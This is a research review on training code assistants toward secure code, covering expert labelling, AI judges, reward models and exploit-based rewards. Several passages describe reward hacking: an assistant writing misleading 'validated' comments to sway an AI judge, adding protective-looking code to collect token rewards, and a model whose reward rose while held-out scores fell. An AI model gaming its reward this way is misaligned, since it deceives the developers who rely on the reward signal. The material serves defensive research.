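The three results for Devign are too far apart to be chance. The checkers defined a correct label differently, so the measured accuracy depends partly on how strict they were. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. Ding and colleagues rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions.

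Some false labels do more harm in training than others. A pair of code samples that differ only in variable names mostly wastes effort. An incomplete fix is worse, because the model learns to prefer code that is still vulnerable. *R+R* (2025) found both incomplete fixes and sound code marked as faulty in VulRepair, a data set for training models to repair code.

### Do experts agree with each other?

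Two security researchers, with three and five years of experience, checked the labels of 300 functions for Risse and colleagues. They could read the fix and, in many cases, a public report describing the flaw, but they agreed on only 82% of the functions before discussing them.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

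Here chance agreement was about 50%, so κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. The two checkers in the study by Croft and colleagues agreed about as closely, with a κ of 0.63.

If two experts are equally good, make independent mistakes, and agree 82% of the time, then each is right 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 97% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

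How much reviewers agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two people checked C programs for a fixed list of weaknesses and agreed with a κ of 0.96. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019), three people reviewed code from the programming site Stack Overflow and scored only 0.26 on a related measure. The whole process took 868 hours. In *VICBench* (2026), two annotators tried to identify the exact commit that introduced a known flaw and agreed in 71 of 100 cases.

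These scores aren't strictly comparable. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that κ falls when one answer dominates, as it usually does in security. Suppose two experts each flag 5 of 100 programs, and only 2 programs are flagged by both. They agree on 94 programs, but κ is only 0.37.

All these people judged single programs or known flaws, so the results don't directly measure how well experts would compare two AI-written answers. The closest evidence is the earlier study by Lunghi and colleagues, in which two experienced engineers agreed about the security of only 33 of 50 AI-written programs. A developer who pays for expert comparisons should expect a fair amount of disagreement and have several experts judge at least some of the same pairs.

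### What an expert needs to be told

Risse and colleagues confirmed that 151 of their 300 functions were vulnerable, and in every case they needed information from outside the function to be sure. For example, one function divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but there is no vulnerability if every caller checks for zero first. In most cases, the missing information was either what another function did or which values the callers could supply.

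Whether the user lookup is vulnerable also depends on context, since the pasted query is harmless if it only ever receives names from a fixed list. But a rater comparing the two versions doesn't have to decide whether an attack is possible. The parameterized query does the same job and is safe whatever code calls it, so the rater should prefer it either way. When a flaw has a fix that is right almost everywhere, comparing programs is easier than labeling them, and the argument about context is a weaker objection to preference data than to data sets of single functions.

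No single version of the invoice page is right everywhere, because customers and accountants need different ones. If the request said which group the page serves and included the sentence "Customers may read only their own invoices, and accountants may read all of them", most programmers, not just security experts, could tell which version is right in seconds.

The model also needs that sentence. Suppose 80% of such pages are for customers and the experts know which ones, but the training requests don't include this information. The version with the check then wins 80% of comparisons, which gives a margin of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of including the check by about a million. The assistant would add it almost every time and break the other 20% of pages, even though every expert judgment was correct.

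Training pairs made from committed fixes can lack this information too. A maintainer who adds an ownership check presumably knows the company's rule. But SafeCoder used GPT-4 to write the requests, and instructed it to describe what the two versions of the code have in common and leave out any security features. For the invoice page, GPT-4 would probably write "show an invoice by its number", so the pair would have the correct label but not the rule that justifies it.

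Some AI-written code raises the same difficulty. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of insecure code that passes its tests, classifies nine cases, about 5% of the total, as code whose security depends on how someone deploys it.

### What expert comparisons would cost

Suppose three experts each spend nine minutes on a pair, about as long as the developers in CodePrefBench did, and each earns $100 an hour. Each pair would take 27 minutes of work and cost $45. Labeling 10,000 pairs would cost $450,000 and take 4,500 hours, more than two years for one person working full time.

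A large AI company could easily pay this, and several were already hiring specialists to label data in 2025.

Nine minutes is probably too short. Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on their 300 functions, or at least 15 minutes per function for each researcher, even though they could see the fix. At 15 minutes a pair, the cost rises to $750,000. In *Lost at C*, searching each short program thoroughly took about an hour. At that pace, having just one expert read both programs in every pair would cost about $2 million.

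Most of the money would also go to pairs that don't help the assistant learn to write secure code. Suppose a tenth of requests involve risky input, and the assistant handles those securely 70% of the time. Only 42% of the pairs for risky requests would contain one secure and one vulnerable program. About 420 of 10,000 random pairs would therefore be useful, at more than $1,000 each. Choosing only risky requests would reduce the cost per useful pair to about $107, so the choice of requests matters much more than the experts' hourly rate.

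Experts are also too slow to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A run with 1,000 steps, 64 tasks per step and eight attempts per task produces 512,000 programs. Experts would need 76,800 hours to read each program once at nine minutes per program, and training would have to stop after every step to wait for their results. The reward would instead have to come from a reward model trained on expert comparisons.

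### Where expert time does the most good

Experts probably add little by comparing two versions of a user lookup, because a static analyzer can distinguish them much faster. Their time is better spent on work that affects many programs.

One such job is auditing samples. Ding and colleagues found from a sample of only 50 functions that most of Devign's labels were wrong by their standard. An audit can also put an upper limit on how common missed flaws are. If an expert reads 300 random programs that passed all the automatic checks and finds no flaws, the developer can be 95% confident that the expert would find a flaw in fewer than about 1% of such programs. At nine minutes per program, the audit costs $4,500. If the expert notices only half of the flaws, the upper limit on the true rate is about 2%.

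The sample has to include enough programs where the vulnerability could occur. If only ten of the 300 programs show private records, the audit provides very little evidence about missing ownership checks. A developer worried about missing checks should draw a separate sample of programs that show private records and give the expert the access rules for each one.

Experts can also write security rules for the model to follow. Fu and colleagues wrote short rules for their 91 tasks, such as checking that an array index is within bounds, and forced the model to satisfy them as it generated code. With these rules, CodeGen produced code that was both secure and working 51.25% of the time, compared with 36.3% for SVEN without them. They say an undergraduate security course provides enough knowledge to write such rules.

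The comparison makes the rules look more effective than they are, because the people who wrote them knew which flaw each task was likely to produce. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the rules using analyzer reports on the original model's code, the method clearly helped two models on one benchmark but hurt two others.

Rules can improve the labels too. Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul data set with two automatic rules. The first labels a function vulnerable if it was the only one a fix changed, and the second relies on experts' descriptions in public vulnerability records. In samples, 86% of the first rule's labels and 92% of the second's were correct, close to SVEN's 94%. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, compared with SVEN's 803.

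For the invoice page, an expert helps most by writing a seed task that states who may read which records. A developer can then vary the task to cover medical records, private messages or payslips, restricting some to their owner and opening others to all staff. The model has to read the access rule each time, because it can't succeed by always adding the same condition. The expert needs to write the seed task carefully, since a wrong access rule would spoil every variation.

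Checking automatic graders is probably the best use of security experts' time. A grader that misses a kind of flaw repeats the mistake whenever it scores a program with that flaw, while a wrong comparison affects only one pair in the training data. After reading only 42 programs, Dai and colleagues discovered that CodeQL was missing most of the flaws. At an hour per program and the assumed rate of $100 an hour, that check would cost $4,200.

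## Can an AI judge replace the rater?

On the security pairs in CodePrefBench, several AI models chose the secure program more than 97% of the time, while developers scored about 60%. An AI judge is also cheap enough to read every program in a training run, which no team of experts could do.

Developers can use AI judgment in two ways. An AI critic writes comments on code for a human rater, who still makes the choice. A vulnerability reward model scores the code without a human rater, and training uses that score directly.

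### A critic that helps the rater

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize ChatGPT's code. For most of the training data, contractors edited a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug, explained the bug in writing, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on that model.

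One example uses a task from the study by Perry and colleagues, in which a program may open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir_old`, would also pass, and that an attacker could get around the check with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location.

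The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about fifty minutes on a critique but caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and the company was beginning to build such critics into its rating process.

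In the earlier formula for preference training, a critic raises the detection probability d. If it raised d from 5% to 50% for some flaw, with q still at 0.4, the reward margin would go from −0.28 to +0.85. A critic that invents a flaw in the secure program would make the rater more likely to prefer the insecure one. The study covered bugs of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much d would rise for vulnerabilities. A person still has to read every pair, which is too slow for reinforcement learning.

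### SecCoderX: a judge without a rater

SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaces the human rater with an 8-billion-parameter model that judges each program. GRPO then trains the assistant on those judgments.

The method starts with coding tasks on which the assistant is likely to make a security mistake. The researchers took vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and from R2Vul, a collection in five languages that Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) built from public vulnerability records. For each function, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested five or ten software projects in which similar code could plausibly appear. It then wrote a task for each project, in a randomly chosen language, that was likely to lead a programmer into the same type of flaw. For example, a function with a pasted SQL query might lead to tasks about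 a login service, an administration page and a reporting tool. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types, each labeled with its CWE number.

The judge started as Qwen3-8B, an open model. It first learned from about 37,000 examples in which GPT-4.1 describes what a piece of code does, lists the flaws it might have and checks for each one. Reinforcement learning on R2Vul then rewarded correct verdicts. When the judge scores the assistant's code, it also receives the task's CWE number. For a task based on SQL injection, it only has to decide whether the program contains that flaw. This makes the judge more accurate, but the assistant can introduce a different flaw without losing any reward.

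Writing unit tests for all these tasks would have cost too much, so SecCoderX uses resemblance to the assistant's earlier code as a stand-in for functional correctness. The assistant writes one reference answer per task before training. Each later attempt earns

r = r_format + r_vul + r_length + r_vul × r_length × (1 + r_structure)

- r_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise.
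- r_vul is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one.
- r_length is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the reference, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for anything beyond those limits.
- r_structure, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the reference's syntax tree reappears in the new program.

Suppose the reference is a 20-line program that contains the pasted user lookup. With invented values for structure, three attempts would score as follows.

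| Attempt | r_vul | r_length | r_structure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized query | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Pasted query, same as the reference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nearly empty program | 2 | −2 | 0.1 | −3.4 |

An empty program passes the judge, but the last term of the formula penalizes it heavily, so the assistant does best by making a small repair to the code it would otherwise have written.

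### What SecCoderX gained

The researchers trained three open models and compared the results with ProSec and SafeCoder. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over the CyberSecEval and CWEval benchmarks.

| | Safety | Function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| SecCoderX | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |
| ProSec | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| SafeCoder | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 |

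The combined score is the share of tests a program passes if the program is safe, and zero if it is unsafe. It is more lenient than the secure-and-functional rate because a safe program that fails half its tests still gets half a point.

The two older methods did badly because many of the programs they produced no longer worked. The comparison is a little unfair to ProSec, because the researchers had to reproduce it for this model using training data made for CodeLlama. But ProSec also cut CodeLlama's combined score from 20.0 to 11.6, so the mismatched training data isn't the main problem.

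SecCoderX's gain is modest, and most of it comes from CyberSecEval. That benchmark has no unit tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the programs worked. On CWEval, which runs real tests, the combined score rose only from 32.9 to 34.3, and the functionality score fell from 60.2 to 56.1. The CWEval safety scores are consistent with a total of 119 tasks, which would mean the trained model wrote safe code on six more tasks than before. Neither benchmark used the reward judge for grading, so the gain isn't circular the way many static-analysis results are.

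To see what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers removed one part at a time.

| Part removed | Safety | Function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | −6.0 | +3.4 | −2.6 |
| Length | −5.7 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Structure | +2.0 | −5.6 | +0.5 |
| Format | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Without the judge's verdict, safety would be about 48.1, almost the same as before training, so the judge supplied the security signal. The length term mattered nearly as much, perhaps because it kept the assistant looking for small repairs instead of writing different programs. Removing the structure or format term slightly raised the combined score, so the full formula isn't the best by the researchers' own measure, though differences of half a point could be noise.

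### How good is the judge?

On the PrimeVul test, the judge had a precision of 50.3% and a recall of 80.7%. Interpreting those numbers requires knowing how much of the test is vulnerable. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the paired version of the test and reported that it contains 435 vulnerable functions and their 435 non-vulnerable counterparts. That total matches the 870 samples in the SecCoderX evaluation.

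The judge therefore flagged 351 of the 435 vulnerable functions. Its precision was 50.3%, so it must have flagged 698 functions in all, including 347 sound ones. It flagged 80.7% of the vulnerable functions and 79.8% of the sound ones. Flagging four in five functions at random would do about as well.

The other three tests also seem to be split about evenly, so the same calculation works for them.

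| Test | Vulnerable programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 80.7% | 79.8% | +0.9 |
| ProSec | 89.2% | 68.3% | +20.9 |
| SVEN | 84.0% | 61.0% | +23.0 |
| R2Vul | 71.0% | 26.7% | +44.3 |

The judge did best on R2Vul, but that is also the easiest test. Its sound examples are mostly unrelated functions, not repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, so a judge can do well by learning which sorts of code tend to have flaws. The judge had also trained on other examples from R2Vul. Such a result may carry over poorly to other tests. Weyssow and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter judge flagged 85% of vulnerable programs and about 30% of sound ones on R2Vul, but on PrimeVul it flagged 75% of vulnerable functions and 76% of sound ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

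The SecCoderX researchers compared judges mainly by F1, a kind of average of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is a poor measure for a reward, because a judge that flags everything on a balanced test scores 66.7%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. That is higher than every judge in the researchers' PrimeVul comparison, including GPT-4.1 (59.9%) and their own judge (62.0%). Real detectors also make this mistake. MSIVD, an older detector that Weyssow and colleagues tested, called every C#, JavaScript and Java function vulnerable and had F1 scores between 66% and 68%.

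Training raised the judge's F1 on PrimeVul from 41% to 62% without improving its ability to tell vulnerable functions from non-vulnerable ones. The original Qwen3-8B flagged about 35% of each kind, and the trained judge flagged about 80% of each. On R2Vul, training did improve this ability, and the difference between the two flag rates rose from about 25 points to 44.

Errors in PrimeVul's labels explain some of the poor result, but most of the labels are right. A better explanation is that the test uses single functions from large C and C++ projects, and the evidence of a vulnerability is often in another function. GPT-4.1 did better than the SecCoderX judge but still not well, flagging 66% of the vulnerable functions and 55% of the safe ones.

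### How a weak judge can still train a model

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO with a judge that gives rewards of 0 or 1 and sometimes gets them wrong. After GRPO has adjusted the rewards within each group, sound programs have an average advantage over flawed ones of

J / σ

Here J is the judge's recall minus the share of sound programs it flags, the difference shown in the table above, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training moves toward secure code if J is positive and toward flawed code if J is negative. A small positive J moves training only weakly toward secure code, but with enough examples the random mistakes largely cancel out.

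If 30% of the assistant's attempts are flawed, a perfect judge gives sound programs an advantage of 2.18 over flawed ones. The advantage falls to 0.90 if the judge is only as accurate as SecCoderX's was on R2Vul, to 0.48 at its accuracy on ProSec, and to 0.02 at its accuracy on PrimeVul. These figures are only a rough guide, because SecCoderX's real reward has more parts than this calculation includes.

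The ProSec test is probably the closest to the training conditions, since it also uses code that AI models wrote for tasks likely to bring out a particular flaw. A judge that gives about a fifth of a perfect judge's signal could plausibly produce SecCoderX's modest safety gain. A judge as bad as the PrimeVul result suggests could hardly have done so. The gain did depend on the judge, since it disappeared when the researchers removed the judge's verdict.

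The formula treats the judge's mistakes as random, but a real judge makes some of them consistently. If it always misses a certain kind of flaw, J for that flaw is zero or below, and more training won't help.

As with any check, the judge's precision also falls as flaws become rarer. Weyssow and colleagues measured a similar effect with a small judge for Java, whose F1 fell from 85% on a balanced test to 39% when there were ten secure functions for every vulnerable one.

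### Scoring parts of a program

A single verdict on a long program doesn't show which line was at fault. Two methods from February 2026 are meant to give the assistant more precise feedback.

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scores code block by block while the assistant is still writing. Each block gets a score r between −1 (vulnerable) and 1 (safe). The score for the whole program is a weighted average in which a block's weight is proportional to exp(−r/τ), so risky blocks count for more and safe code is less able to offset them. For example, three blocks with invented scores of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8 have a plain average of 0.33, but their weighted score with τ = 1 is −0.35. Yu and colleagues used the scores to choose among several possible continuations, which makes the output safer without changing the assistant. They suggest the scores could also serve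 as a training reward.

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the assistant itself, using a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, as a teacher. The teacher reads each program and marks the tokens that implement something securely, and each marked token earns a reward of 0.2. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it also sets a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws, and the method spreads that penalty evenly over every token in the program.

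For the parameterized user lookup, the teacher would presumably reward the question mark and `(name,)`. The pasted version would get no such reward and would get the penalty on all its tokens. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because a flaw is often something missing, such as a check, which can't be blamed on any single token.

However, the penalty seems small in comparison. Its cap is also 0.2, and if that cap applies to the whole program, as the formula implies, two secure tokens are enough to outweigh it. An assistant could then earn more by adding code that looks protective than by removing a flaw.

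| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CWEval, C and C++ (works and is secure) | CodeLMSec (secure) | CyberSecEval (secure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Plus ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Plus token-level rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The CWEval scores in this table are consistent with a total of 52 tasks, so the improvement over the original model is five tasks. The rate also rose in Python, from 45.0% to 54.2%, although the training code was C and C++.

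Ordinary reinforcement learning undid some of the gains from fine-tuning, and token-level rewards more than recovered the loss. The greater precision of those rewards may not be the reason, because the two methods also differed in the quality of the judge. Only the token-level method used the 480-billion-parameter teacher, while the ordinary method used a separate reward model. A fairer test would have the same teacher give one verdict per program.

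### Frontier models as vulnerability finders

The judges in these training experiments are small or old models, but the best models now find serious flaws in real software. Shahriar and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic's Claude Code Security and OpenAI's Codex Security are products built to find such flaws.

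Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on the PrimeVul pairs, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. When they varied what the request said about the code's author, the models' precision stayed between 49% and 55%, close to the 50% that flagging functions at random would give.

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model searching Firefox has the whole project and can look up which values reach a function. It can also leave doubtful findings out of its report, and finding 22 real flaws is valuable however many others it misses. A reward judge has to give a verdict on every program, including the doubtful ones. The Firefox count also doesn't include a false-positive rate, which a developer would need before using the same model as a judge.

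Having a frontier model investigate each program at length would probably give a better reward, but a training run can produce half a million programs. It would be cheaper to have the frontier model examine a sample, have experts check some of its findings, and use the findings to correct the small judge.

### Can the assistant persuade the judge?

Shahriar and colleagues varied only the text around the code. In one experiment, the request said either that missing a flaw could cause a security breach or that recognizing safe code keeps development running smoothly. The breach warning raised the share of vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 flagged by 21.5 percentage points and the share of sound functions it flagged by 21.7 points. In another experiment, the request said that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable or as safe. The "vulnerable" label raised the same two shares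 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 28.1 and 32.4 points. The models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

A developer can prevent most of this by using the same request every time. But the assistant writes the comments inside the code, and these can also influence a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested how AI judges assess the functional correctness of code in five programming languages. Comments that declared the code correct, appeals to authority and longer variable names typically made the judges more favorable, and every judge tested was highly susceptible to them.

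In training, this encourages reward hacking. If a comment such as "input validated by the security team" makes the judge slightly more likely to pass a program, the assistant will tend to write it more often, whether or not anyone validated the input. SecCoderX's length term wouldn't stop this, since a 20-line program can gain ten lines of comments without penalty. Deleting comments before the judge reads the code is an easy defense, but it leaves variable names that could also sway the judge.

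Irrelevant cues can also mislead judges that compare two programs. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested twelve kinds of cue in the judge's prompt, including the order of the two answers and signs of which model wrote them. Irrelevant text lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. They recommend running each comparison in both orders.

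Another of the twelve biases is self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own kind of output. This matters for SecCoderX because its judge and two of its three assistants are Qwen models. GRPO removes much of the problem because it compares attempts by the same assistant, so a bonus that every attempt gets makes no difference. The preference would still do harm where the secure program looks less like typical Qwen code than the vulnerable one.

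### Do the judge and the assistant miss the same flaws?

If the judge and the assistant learn from similar data, the judge may miss the very flaws that the assistant writes. Quan and colleagues accept that their teacher's security knowledge limits what the assistant can learn.

The data used to train a judge can have the same limitation. For R2Vul, GPT-4o read each function before and after a fix, along with the public description of the flaw, and rated how directly the function was responsible. R2Vul kept only the top-rated functions as vulnerable examples, which in C meant 4,979 of the 6,715 that GPT-4o considered at all related to the flaw. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 100 accepted functions and confirmed 93%. They didn't report checking the rejected ones, so if GPT-4o fails to recognize some kind of flaw, that kind could be missing from both the training data and the test,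 and the judge's score wouldn't reveal the gap.

But a model can often recognize a flaw that it also writes, as the models in *Broken by Default* did. An assistant writing a program has to attend to many things, while a judge can concentrate on one question. So even a judge from the same model family as the assistant can usefully penalize well-known flaws. It is much less likely to help when neither model has learned to recognize a flaw, or when both lack the same fact needed to spot it.

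### The judge and the two example programs

The user lookup suits an AI judge. Pasting input into a SQL query is one of the most familiar flaws, and a judge given the number CWE-89 (SQL injection) should usually flag it. But the judge also has to pass the parameterized version, and SecCoderX's judge flagged more than half of the repaired programs in SVEN. The three-line lookup would not have appeared by itself in SecCoderX's training, because the researchers dropped every task with a reference answer shorter than five lines.

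On the invoice page, SecCoderX's reward can work against security, because it favors keeping any flaw in the reference answer that the judge misses. Suppose the reference answer leaves out the ownership check, as the assistant usually does, and the judge finds no flaw in the code with or without it. An exact copy of the reference has a structure score of 1 and earns 8. Adding the check changes the syntax tree. If that lowers the structure score to 0.8, an invented figure, the secure version earns 7.6. The difference is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if the attempts differ in nothing else, a gap of 0.4 has the same effect as a gap of 4.

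In SecCoderX's formula, the judge receives the program and the CWE number, but not the request. The number CWE-639 would point the judge to authorization, but it would still have to guess who may read an invoice, even if the request stated the rule.

The remedy is to show the judge the request and make sure it states the access rule. An AI judge has an advantage over a static analyzer here because it can use a rule written in ordinary English, without anyone turning it into code. A developer could check whether the judge uses the rule by submitting the code for the same invoice page twice, once with the rule for customers and once with the rule for accountants. The code is vulnerable in the first case and correct in the second, so a judge that gives the same verdict both times isn't using the rule.

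## Can attacking the running code reward security?

An exploit test sends the program what an attacker would send and checks what the program does. It doesn't have to recognize the vulnerability in the code, so a reassuring comment that might sway an AI judge doesn't affect the result. However, someone has to write the attack.

### Exploit tests for the two example programs

For the user lookup, an exploit test is very short:

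```python
def test_injection(db):            # db contains alice and bob
    assert not find_user(db, "' OR TRUE; --")
```

No user has that name, so a secure lookup returns no users. The pasted query returns both users and fails the test. The table must contain users, because the pasted query would return nothing from an empty table and pass.

A lookup that deletes apostrophes from the name before pasting it into the query would also pass this test. An ordinary unit test that looks up O'Reilly would catch it, because the program would search for OReilly instead.

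The test for the invoice page logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice:

```python
def test_other_customer(client):
    log_in(client, "ana")
    response = client.get("/invoices/1042")     # belongs to Birch Dental
    assert "Birch Dental" not in response.text
```

The original page fails, and the version with the ownership check passes. This attack is simpler than the SQL injection because it needs no special characters. But whoever wrote it had to know that invoice 1042 belongs to someone else and think of the rule that customers may not read each other's invoices. The injection test would suit almost any user lookup at any company, while the invoice test would be wrong if Ana were an accountant who was allowed to read customers' invoices.

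### Testing function and security on the same task

A function that does nothing passes both exploit tests. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing each program for function and security together. The benchmark has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task describes a function without mentioning security and comes with functional tests, security tests and at least two reference programs. One reference program passes every test, and another passes the functional tests but fails a security test. Together they confirm that a programmer could plausibly make the mistake and could also avoid it without losing any function.

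The security tests check what the code does when it runs, not how it looks. Depending on the task, they check whether the program altered data it shouldn't have, accessed memory outside its bounds, or ran past a time limit. The time limit matters for some of the newest models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* ran CWEval on 32 models and found that earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek solved a search task with a plain text search, while the newest ones treated the user's search text as a regular expression, a pattern that describes which text to match. An attacker can write a pattern that keeps the program busy for a very long time.

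A program counts as a success only if it passes both sets of tests, so code that is safe because it does nothing does not count. SafeCoder, the method that trains on committed fixes, did worse by this standard than in its own evaluation, which measured security and function on separate tasks and found much safer code with no loss of function. On CWEval, SafeCoder training cut the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the programs that worked, the secure share hardly changed (45% before, 48% after). Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

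A reward can combine a program's function and security scores in several ways. In this table, each score is 0 or 1.

| User lookup | Average of the two scores | 1 only if both pass | Function × (1 + security) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pasted | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average, which REAL used with its static detector, gives the same reward to an empty function as to a working one with a vulnerability. Requiring both function and security removes the empty function's reward, but then a weak model gets no reward for progress on function alone. The last formula avoids both problems in this simple case.

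### Larger test sets, and attacks on C programs

*SeCodePLT* (2024) shows how to get more tests from limited expert work. The researchers started with about 1,600 examples that people had checked, each with a vulnerable program, a repaired one, and tests for function and security. A language model then reworded the tasks and renamed variables, which brought the total to about 5,900 examples in Python, C, C++ and Java. The researchers reran the tests on every variation and dropped those where the vulnerable program passed or the repaired one failed.

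One of the Python tasks asks for a function that manages users' permissions, and its tests check for missing authorization. So tests can check an access rule if the task's designer also makes up the rule. But rewording a task doesn't produce a new rule, so the larger set covers no more access rules than the original examples.

Testers can recognize many flaws in C and C++ without anyone specifying a rule, because no program should read or write outside its own memory. A program that does so may keep running normally, so CWEval compiles its C programs with AddressSanitizer, which checks every memory access and reports invalid ones as they occur. Fuzzing goes further by running a program on many random or slightly altered inputs. In the C programs that multiply two numbers to calculate how much memory to request, a fuzzer might eventually try numbers large enough to make the multiplication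 overflow, and AddressSanitizer would then report the write past the end of the allocated memory.

*SeCodePLT* uses fuzzing to produce functional tests. It repeatedly alters an input known to crash a real project and runs the results on the repaired version. Inputs that don't crash it become the tests, and because they resemble the attack, they tend to reach the function being tested. To grade a model, *SeCodePLT* puts the model's function into the project, recompiles it, and runs both the attack and these tests. One task involves a decoder for Nikon photos that works safely only if the image width is even. That requirement is apparent only from another function, so the model has to see that function too.

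Fuzzing is awkward to use as a reward because a short run may miss the flaw and a long one delays training. The experiments below used prepared attacks instead.

### Training with attacks as the reward

The most direct test so far comes from Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. Their system, FALCON, works in four steps:

1. An AI attacker reads the task and the code, and writes short scripts that call the program with hostile input. It must not say what the right output would be.
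2. A filter discards scripts that fake a result, for example by opening a secret file themselves and then reporting a leak.
3. The remaining scripts run in an isolated environment, which records what the program did, such as the commands it ran and the output it produced.
4. A crash detector and 21 fixed rules, which the researchers derived from CWE entries, decide whether the record shows a violation. An AI judge can settle unclear cases, but the researchers left it out of reinforcement learning.

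The researchers compared several ways to decide whether a program is vulnerable, using CWEval's own attacks as the standard. The last column is again recall minus the share of secure programs flagged as vulnerable.

| Method | Vulnerable cases flagged | Secure cases flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading the code | 33.6% | 18.0% | +15.6 |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% | +21.5 |
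| GPT-5.2, reading the record of the attack | 99.8% | 23.9% | +75.9 |
| FALCON's fixed rules, reading the record | 97.4% | 2.3% | +95.1 |

GPT-5.2 did far better when it judged what the program had done than when it had to work that out from the code. But the comparison favors the methods in the last two rows, because someone had already supplied a working attack. It measures how well each method interprets an attack, but doesn't measure how often FALCON's attacker would find one.

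Le and colleagues used GRPO to train two small models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Half the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The other half was 0 if an attack produced a violation and 1 otherwise, even if no attack had run properly. They chose this lenient rule because repeatedly penalizing sound code would push the model toward overcautious programs that work less well.

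They compared attacks as a reward with REAL's static analyzer and with SecCodePRM, the AI judge that scores code block by block. All the models trained on 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+. The table shows how often their code was both secure and functional on 164 other tasks from the same set, measured by the benchmark's own tests, which none of the rewards used.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
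|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| AI judge (SecCodePRM) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyzer and judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks (FALCON) | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Models rewarded using attacks scored more than 10 points higher than models rewarded using the static analyzer, at both sizes. With the analyzer or the judge alone, the 3B model's reward kept rising late in training while its score on the held-out tasks fell, a typical sign of reward hacking.

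Adding either the analyzer or the judge to the attack reward helped further, but combining the analyzer with the judge didn't. A likely reason is that attacks rarely flag secure code but find only the vulnerabilities they test for, while the analyzer and the judge detect more vulnerabilities and make more mistakes.

All the models were graded with tests that run the code, which may favor a reward that also runs the code. REAL's experiments had the opposite bias because they were graded with a static detector. But a failed security test shows that the code actually misbehaves, while an analyzer's alert may be false.

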